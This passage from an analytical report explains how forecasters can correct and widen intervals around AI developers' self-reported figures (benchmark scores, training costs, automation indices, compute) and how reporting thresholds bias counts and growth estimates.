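| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

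Epoch tested whether each of the eight models' gaps was larger than chance would explain, and none was. The average gap is 0.7 points in the developers' favour. Combining Epoch's standard errors gives a standard error of about 1.0 points for that average, so it is compatible with no bias. The Mistral row doesn't really belong, because Mistral published no score of its own and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without that row, the average gap is 1.1 points.

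With standard errors of two to three points, Epoch's test would have flagged only exaggerations of about five points or more. Most of that error probably comes from the small number of questions, since a model that gets 85% right on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points from this source alone. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so much of this error should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Consistent with this, the gaps across the seven true self-reports have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, much less than Epoch's errors would predict. Judged by that spread, the average gap of 1.1 points has a standard error of 0.4 and looks real. So there probably is a small upward bias on this benchmark, but one point doesn't matter for most forecasts.

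Larger gaps occur, even on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch AI reports on another page about its data that its own 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings, and noted that those who run benchmarks often don't report which settings they used. The model is missing from the table because Epoch included only each developer's best-performing model.

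All of this applies only to tests that outsiders can rerun. Anyone can buy access to a released model and ask it the same public questions, so a developer that inflated its GPQA score would expect someone to notice within days. Outsiders can't check an unreleased model, an in-house test, a compute total or a claim about how much research AI now does in this way. The evidence from GPQA is also becoming less useful, because Artificial Analysis measured Astra's score at 96.3%, which leaves room to exaggerate by less than four points.

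### When test conditions decide the score

Testers run even simple benchmarks differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several public tools for running GPQA and finds that they word the prompt differently and have different default settings for randomness. Developers' scores still match independent runs, perhaps because these settings have little effect on multiple-choice questions. The settings matter much more on long, difficult problems.

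OpenAI's o3 model is a well-known example. In December 2024 Mark Chen, the firm's chief research officer, said on a livestream that o3 could get over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics on which every other available model scored below 2%. He specified "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing on each answer. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

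*Nobody's Perfect*, an article on Techstrong.ai, lists Epoch's suggested reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model, more computing per answer, or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime. The o3 that OpenAI sold also used less computing than the one it had demonstrated. OpenAI had not hidden the weaker result, since its December results included a lower bound that matched Epoch's score, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out. A forecaster who used the headline figure was off by a factor of 2.5 for four months, while one who used the lower bound was about right from the start. When a developer gives a range, the lower end is the safer guess at what customers will get.

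Epoch was not wholly independent here either. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and paid for the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Still, it is reassuring that Epoch published a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation found a much larger gap by testing one model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a benchmark. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning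 between requests and compresses long conversations. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, higher than its best score without them.

Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, so its scores are better for comparing firms or drawing a trend. Scores from the provider's harness are closer to what a paying customer can achieve. OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness made its models look weaker than they were. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. The complaint is fair, because testing a model under conditions that hold it back also leads forecasters to underestimate what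 it can do.

People were misled when they compared scores from the two series. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW had printed it too. The 7.8% came from the standard harness and the 99.9% from a different one. On the same harness, the score rose by 55 points, not 92. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so independent testing did not prevent the mistake. To avoid it, a forecaster has to record the harness next to each score and compare only scores from the same harness.

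### A true figure with a narrow definition

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for its V3 model, which many readers took for the cost of building a frontier model. Its technical report reached that figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries and hardware purchases. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, which at a guess of $30,000 each were worth about $60 million, eleven times the reported cost.

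Outsiders could check the part that DeepSeek did report. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The main stage took 2.664 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the chips could have performed 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, so DeepSeek would have needed to reach about a third of peak, which is ordinary. DeepSeek supplied all of these figures, so their agreement doesn't prove them, but a firm that had invented its chip-hours would also have had to invent a matching model size and dataset.

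DeepSeek's figure was therefore narrow rather than false. A forecaster can use it to estimate the rental cost of one final run and compare that with the same cost at another firm. Comparing it with a competitor's whole research budget would make DeepSeek look many times more efficient than it was and inflate any estimate of algorithmic efficiency based on the comparison.

### What staff believe about their own speed

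People can also be wrong about their own work. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article on the trial, reports that the programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without. If "20%" means 20% less time, the ratio of time with AI to time without it was about 1.5 times what they believed.

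The tools in that trial are old now, so the slowdown shouldn't go into a forecast about 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives newer data, in which programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR also found that many participants were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the estimate probably understates the time saved. The size of the error in people's judgement in the first trial is still relevant, because nothing suggests that better tools make users better at timing themselves.

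Anthropic's staff polls should be read with self-reporting bias in mind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the firm's best internal model in the autumn of 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which was studying the firm at the time, called the polls very weak evidence. Staff had answered informally on Slack with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

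The second objection follows from arithmetic. If AI makes half of a job 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would just double the speed. The same bottleneck comes up in the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, who tried to estimate research gains from Anthropic's figures on code output. A firm can easily count lines of code, but research also depends on experiments and decisions that more code may not speed up.

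Official reports can have this problem too. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR kept that criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make.

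### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That is probably right, but it means relying on the companies for the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely patchy and voluntary.

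The most ambitious attempt so far is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic first published in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

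IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, which it sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models then assigned the automation levels.

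Outsiders can't repeat the ratings because they don't have the task records. Claude may overrate or underrate its own contribution. If Anthropic uses a newer Claude for the next edition, both the rater and the work it rates will have changed, and the measured growth will reflect both changes. It's also unclear whether Anthropic would prefer a high or a low number. It was preparing to sell shares, which is a reason to want an impressive figure, but its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research, which is a reason to keep the figure modest.

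The rise from under 1% to 26% may also overstate the change in automation, because the index counts tasks above a cut-off. If automation levels are spread across tasks in a bell curve, with 90% of tasks above AL3 and 26% above AL4, the standard deviation is about half a level. An increase of about 0.9 of a level in typical work at Anthropic over the six months would then be enough to raise the share above AL4 from 1% to 26%.

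The choice of curve matters just as much for dates. On a straight line through the two points, Claude leads half the work in about February 2027. If the bell curve moves at a constant speed, Claude gets there before the end of 2026. Two points aren't enough to show which curve is right, so any date someone extrapolates from the index mostly reflects the curve they picked.

An outside check would be inexpensive. If independent raters examined 300 randomly chosen tasks and the true share were 26%, their estimate would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a serious bias in Claude's ratings. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic has suggested that other labs could reproduce the index with third-party validation, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor key metrics. Until they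 have done so, the index is good evidence that automation is rising but not of how fast.

### What METR could and could not check

METR has come closest to an independent check. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Progress on Anthropic's in-house benchmark index sped up 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

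Here a developer and an outside group both estimated the same quantity, which is rare. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, a lower and more cautious figure than METR's. According to Infobae, METR attributed the gap to its own estimate including newer models that Anthropic had not released.

But METR used Anthropic's index and data, so any error in those would affect both figures equally. METR also measured the pace of progress, not the share of tasks that Claude leads, so its result supports the 26% only indirectly.

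Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and did so heavily. According to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the firm removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other firms how to go faster. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement, and they have some grounds to do so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies do give it access and free use of their models.

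Anthropic had reported that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work, measured over a single week in July. METR planned to check how the firm divides its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions, according to Globaia. The firm may have had a harmless reason. Still, the figure covers one week that the developer selected and has no outside confirmation, so forecasters shouldn't base a trend on it.

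### What penalties and audits can fix

Developers now risk penalties for misleading the authorities, which should make false statements rarer. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a firm with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. California and New York set much lower limits, but a public finding that a firm had lied about safety would probably harm it more than the fine.

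These penalties work best against false statements, which already seem to be the least common error. None of the gaps described above required one. OpenAI disclosed the conditions behind its 25%, and DeepSeek stated what its cost figure left out. A ban on misleading statements could apply to a firm that hid such conditions, but not to readers who ignored them. California also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so honest misjudgement is deliberately left unpunished. The penalties mostly don't cover selective disclosure either, because a firm doesn't break the law by omitting a benchmark it wasn't legally required to run.

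Auditors could do more, but they need a standard to audit against. Accounting rules define revenue, so an accountant can tell a company that it has overstated its revenue. Buyers of newly listed shares can also sue over a materially false registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, which is a further reason to trust the spending figures in a Form S-1. No comparable standard defines the share of research that an AI leads, or the settings for a mathematics test. The yearly audits in Illinois will examine whether a firm complied with the law, and a firm can comply while reporting a number that nobody else would have reached.

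### Methane from the air

Governments had a similar problem with methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment. Until 2024, the United States reported its emissions to the United Nations every year. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the oil and gas portion largely by multiplying equipment counts, based partly on company reports, by average leak rates. Scientists can check the total because they can detect methane from the air without the operator's permission.

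*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimates emissions of 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of the gas produced, based on ground measurements at facilities checked against aircraft data. This is about 60% more than the official inventory. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) reports that aircraft surveys of six producing regions found emissions of about 3% of gas production, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory.

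The official figure was too low mainly because the agency calculated it from average leak rates, taken from equipment that mostly works. Those averages miss the few sites with faults or abnormal operations that release a large share of the gas. In most of the aerial surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of all well-site emissions. AI incident counts could have the same weakness, since a firm that reports what its monitoring usually catches will miss the rare large event that the monitoring wasn't built for.

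The methane studies also show that a correction factor from one year or region can be badly wrong for another. One study implies multiplying the official figure by 1.6 and the other by about 3, for different years and regions. Within the second study, loss rates ranged from 0.75% to 9.63% of production, so someone who had measured only the cleanest region would have concluded that the official inventory was accurate.

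### Correct the figure and widen the interval

A forecaster can turn such comparisons into a correction. The first step is to find overlapping cases, where a developer and an independent tester measured the same quantity under conditions as close as possible to those of the new report. For each case, take the gap between the reported and the independent figure. Use plain differences for test scores, and logarithms for quantities such as compute or cost, where errors multiply. If the n gaps have mean d and standard deviation s, then

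corrected figure = reported figure − d

90% interval = corrected figure ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are fewer cases, at 1.94 for seven cases and 6.3 for two. The 1/n term accounts for error in the average gap, and the 1 under the root accounts for how the new report's gap may differ from that average.

If a developer reports that a new model scores 80% on GPQA Diamond, the seven true self-reports in Epoch's comparison (d = 1.1, s = 1.0) give a corrected score of 78.9%, with an interval from 76.8% to 80.9%. Adding the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an eighth case lowers the corrected score only to 77.8%, but makes the interval about three times as wide, from 71.2% to 84.3%. Epoch mentioned that model because its scores disagreed, so including it probably overstates the usual error. But leaving it out understates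 the chance of a large error, so the wider interval is better for a forecast that depends on the worst case.

The formula is not useful with very few cases, because they provide very little information about the next one. Applied to the two methane studies, it gives a central correction factor of about 2.2 and an interval that extends by a factor of about 30 in both directions. The forecaster then has to judge how alike the cases are.

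Often there are no overlapping cases, as with the automation index. Even the direction of the bias is then unknown, so correcting the central figure would be guesswork, but forecasters can still widen the interval. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was still unsure of its estimate by a factor of about 1.5 either way. A figure that no outsider has examined should have an interval at least that wide, which turns 26% into a range of roughly 17% to 39%.

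A forecaster estimating growth should also check whether the gap between the reported and independent figures has changed, because only a constant gap cancels out. If the firm changed its test software, definition or rater between two reports, the forecaster should ask for both figures on the same basis, as ARC Prize now publishes them. If the firm can't supply them, the later report starts a new series, and its first point can't be used to measure growth.

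## Find out which firms and models are missing

Correcting reported figures for bias doesn't account for developers that never had to report. The American state laws cover only a handful of the firms that train large models, and the models they miss are smaller, cheaper and more often Chinese or free to download than the ones they cover. These gaps hardly matter for some forecasts but make the reports nearly useless for others.

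### How the rules narrow the field

The compute cut-off in the California and New York laws, 10^26 operations, excludes most candidates even before the second cut-off of $500 million in yearly revenue is applied. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 models came from 12 developers, which is within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the EU Code's drafters had in mind. Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had an estimate above 10^26. Eight had no numerical estimate, so more than two may have exceeded that level.

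The revenue floor excludes young firms that live on investors' money. California's legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A developer above the compute trigger but below the floor has only the basic duties. Such firms could plausibly exist. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, with each chip running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A start-up could raise that much before it has any customers.

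National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the law covers any frontier model that a company builds, offers or runs in the state, even if only in part, so a foreign headquarters does not exempt a firm. A Chinese firm that offered a large enough model to New Yorkers would have the same legal duties, although the state would struggle to enforce them against a company with no staff or assets in the country. The federal rule proposed in 2024 was narrower, covering only American persons and companies, their foreign branches, and people located in the United States.

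### Counts that disagree

The best official estimate comes from that federal proposal, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the number of companies above its thresholds at "between zero and 15" (Federal Register, 2024). The range includes owners of large computing clusters as well as developers, so the number of developers alone could have been lower. When CCIA (2024), a computer industry trade association, objected to the paperwork, it quoted the estimate as 15 companies, which made the upper limit look like a best guess.

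BIS cited Epoch's public tracking of large models when it stated that the trigger exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau should have had better information than anyone else, because it had sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. But the Defense Production Act forbids it to publish survey answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

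Estimates from 2025 differ more sharply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), written during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists two public models above 10^26 FLOP as of that April. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote in October that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, also written after the governor signed the law, states that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

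The Brookings statement is almost certainly wrong. Epoch estimated that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on its training time, the available hardware and the company's statements. Grok-3 would fall below the trigger only if that estimate were more than 4.6 times too high. Epoch later estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Its estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, was already within a factor of five of the trigger, so "several orders of magnitude" can't be right either.

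Brookings also said the law covered five to eight companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both claims could be true only if those companies had already started larger training runs, since starting one is enough to bring a company under the law. The list omits xAI, which had the clearest case for inclusion, but includes Microsoft, which had no model among Epoch's 33. Brookings seems to have listed large AI companies rather than firms with a qualifying model.

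The difference between "two" and "a few" is easier to explain, because some models were close to the trigger. Epoch estimated 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a factor of 1.6 below it. Epoch inferred that figure from benchmark scores, and when it tried the same method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labelled its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Either model could have been on the other side of the trigger from Epoch's estimate.

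Several of these counts also share a source. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* took its figures from Epoch, and BIS cited Epoch too, so agreement between the counts is weaker confirmation than it appears.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through a new state portal by 1 January 2027. If the state publishes the names, forecasters can count the covered firms from an official list instead of estimating. Until then, five to ten large developers is a reasonable working estimate, even though more models should be above the trigger than in 2025.

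### Who is absent

The most important missing developers are Chinese. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the upper European one. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025, although an American government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. China requires security assessments and algorithm registration, but developers file these with Chinese authorities.

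Legislators' idea of a frontier model was wider than the legal definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis listed four examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, so it was far below the trigger. Epoch estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25, which is also below it. The law therefore probably didn't cover at least two of the four examples.

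Many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are missing too. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an older survey of 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, found that almost half were open-weight, and most of those used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP in training. Newer open-weight models are larger, and being open-weight doesn't by itself exempt a model from the rules. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, and its training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was well above the upper European trigger.

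Firms that fine-tune other companies' models can also escape mandatory reporting. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person training the model has used or intends to use. On a natural reading, a firm that downloads a very large model and improves it with a hundredth of the original compute is not a frontier developer. Independent counts have a similar gap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model and acknowledges that some variants excluded this way could be significant. A forecaster who recorded only new base models would have missed R1, which DeepSeek built from V3.

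Even the covered firms don't report most of their computing. Suppose a developer runs 100 experiments of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each. Together they use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but no single run passes even the European upper trigger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes its estimate that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A forecaster therefore can't add up reported training runs to get a firm's total research effort.

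### How soon a missing developer matters

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier shows how long a forecaster can safely ignore the firms that make them. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found lags of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models.

On those figures, a capability that a covered firm reports in January could be in a freely downloadable model by May or August. A forecast of when a capability will be widely available should therefore add closer to half a year than to several years to the frontier date.

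Forecasters should not treat either estimate as a constant. The British figures cover two models and one kind of task, and developers can tune a model to popular tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary use. Both estimates also measure the gap to models that outsiders could test, so they leave out any lead that in-house models have over released ones.

### Growth in a truncated sample

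Reports that begin at 10^26 operations leave out every model below that cut-off. This makes them a truncated sample, which distorts both the average and the estimated growth rate.

Suppose that developers train 63 models a year, close to the 61 notable models with known compute that Epoch's trend implied for 2025. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithms of their training compute follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, so that about two-thirds of the models are within a factor of five of the middle one. If the mean logarithm rises from 25.3 in the first year to 26.0 in the second, the middle model's compute grows fivefold. The number of models above 10^26 then rises from 10 (16%) to about 32 (half).

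For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the cases above a cut-off c is

average above c = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ) / σ

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve below a. In the first year a is 1, and the average is 25.3 + 0.7 × 1.525 = 26.37. In the second year a is 0, and the average is 26.0 + 0.7 × 0.798 = 26.56.

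| Models in the sample | Mean log compute, first year | Mean log compute, second year | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.30 | 26.00 | 5.0-fold |
| Above 10^25 | 25.68 | 26.11 | 2.7-fold |
| Above 10^26 | 26.37 | 26.56 | 1.55-fold |

The average rises slowly because, as all the models get bigger, many newly cross the reporting threshold by a small margin and pull the average down. Ordinary error bars would not reveal this bias. With 10 models in the first year and 32 in the second, the 90% interval for growth is about 1.0 to 2.5, which excludes the true value of five.

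The result depends on the shape of the distribution, and it can be worse. Suppose the largest models follow a power law, so that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the number of models by the same factor. Then the average compute of models above a fixed trigger stays the same even when every model's compute grows fivefold.

The largest run is not affected by this problem because it is above the trigger in both years. In the example, it would typically rise from about 9 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the correct fivefold growth. But if the 63 models are independent draws from the curve, growth measured from the largest run each year has a standard error of nearly a factor of three. The fifth-largest run is also in both samples, and growth measured from it has a standard error of only about a factor of 1.7. The fifth-largest run works best when the number of models trained each year is stable,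 since training more models makes it larger even if nobody scales up.

A forecaster can also recover the growth rate from the share of models that pass the trigger. On a bell curve, the trigger is one standard deviation above the mean when 16% of models pass and at the mean when 50% do. The mean therefore rose by one standard deviation, or 0.7, which again gives fivefold growth. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 would have given 3.2-fold growth. The mandated reports omit models below the trigger, so both the spread and the total number of models have to come from a public dataset.

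### When a few firms are enough

Covering only the few frontier firms does little harm to a forecast of next year's largest training run. According to Epoch AI, five labs represented the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. In its historical data, the typical year had only three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

A new company can reach the frontier quickly. The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, from xAI, which was then less than two years old. A compute threshold covers such a firm as soon as it starts the training run, whereas a revenue threshold might leave it with only the basic duties just as it takes the lead.

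The defence fails for forecasts of diffusion, meaning how many groups will be able to build or run a model of a given capability. Most of the groups that determine that number are below the reporting trigger. A forecaster who counted only covered firms would find five or ten with a capability when anyone with enough hardware could already download a model that has it.

A dataset limited to models above the American reporting trigger of 10^26 FLOP also fails for comparisons between countries. In Epoch's older survey, a quarter of the models above 10^23 FLOP were Chinese. In its 2025 list, 4 of the 33 models (12%) at or above 10^25 FLOP were Chinese, and none of them had an estimate above 10^26. Because the dates differ, part of the decline may reflect time rather than model size. Still, a forecaster who looked only above the American trigger would have concluded that China had no large models,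 and couldn't have measured how far China was from the frontier.

Reporting thresholds most distort estimates of how much compute a fixed capability requires. Suppose that a certain test score takes 10^26 FLOP today and that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A developer could reach the same score with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP next year and with less than 10^25 after a little over two years. The models that show this progress would all fall below the American trigger of 10^26 FLOP. A dataset that starts at 10^26 would leave them out, so efficiency would appear not to improve at all.

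### Few firms, unstable totals

With five to ten firms in a series, one company's change of strategy can look like a change in the whole industry. Suppose eight firms each report their largest run. Seven report runs three times larger than last year's, while the eighth switches to smaller models and its largest run shrinks tenfold. The geometric mean of growth is then 2.0-fold, but median growth is still threefold, so the median is the better summary when there are so few firms.

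AI companies change strategy. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It also reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The rental leaves SpaceX with less compute for its own models and gives two competitors more, but it doesn't change the world's total supply. A forecaster who followed only one of these firms would see a rise or fall that is a poor guide to the total.

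Incident counts are even less stable. If the covered firms report four incidents one year and eight the next, the doubling could be chance. When 12 incidents fall at random over two years with no change in the underlying rate, the second year gets eight or more about 19% of the time.

Having so few firms also limits what an agency can publish. If only two firms contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Larger groups can have a similar problem. Suppose five firms use 100 units of compute in total, with the largest using 70, the second-largest 24 and the other three 6 combined. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 24 from the total and conclude that the largest uses at most 76, which is within 9% of the true figure. Statistical agencies commonly withhold totals that would let one contributor estimate another's figure this closely. California law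 forbids the Office of Emergency Services to include information in its yearly incident report that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, so even an anonymised count may have to omit the details that would make it useful.

An agency with this problem could publish the median firm's growth rate instead of the total, and delay publication by a year so that the figure would be less useful to competitors. Forecasters could still use the figure to measure growth.

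## Correct for compute triggers that lose meaning

The California and New York trigger is fixed at 10^26 operations, but developers' budgets are growing, so more models exceed it and a model above it is less likely to be among the world's most advanced. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient, so a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind can be trained with less compute and stay below the trigger.

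The two trends call for opposite corrections. Suppose that compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year and efficiency grows e-fold (e is a growth factor here, not the constant 2.718). After t years, a line that started at C would have to move to

C × g^t to keep marking the frontier

C / e^t to keep marking the same capability

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put growth in frontier training compute at four- to fivefold a year. Suppose it grows fourfold a year (g = 4) and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year (e = 3). After three years, a trigger set at 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^27 to keep marking the frontier, or fall to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep marking the same capability. These figures differ by a factor of about 1,700, so a forecaster has to decide which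 of the two a trigger should track before correcting it.

### How fast efficiency rises

Published estimates of e differ by more than a factor of ten. The usual historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than 200 results for how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts. Its statistical model separates the gains from extra compute and data from those that came with later methods. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

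Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate used benchmark scores instead, placing different benchmarks on one scale so that old and new models were comparable. The estimated improvement in efficiency was about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 (no improvement) to 50.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that the compute a developer needs for catch-up falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up means matching a score that somebody else has already reached.

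Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what is measured. Training a model to reason can greatly raise its benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so estimates based on benchmarks should be higher than those based on text prediction. Catching up is also easier than discovery, because the developer knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of stronger models. Its own total doesn't include the compute that went into those models, so some of its apparent efficiency comes from other developers' compute. Experiments on frontier-sized models would help settle the matter, but Erben and colleagues call them prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could pay for some.

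The table applies the second formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Efficiency growth per year | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Rental cost after three years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million | 25 months |
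| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $34,000 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $640 | 7 months |

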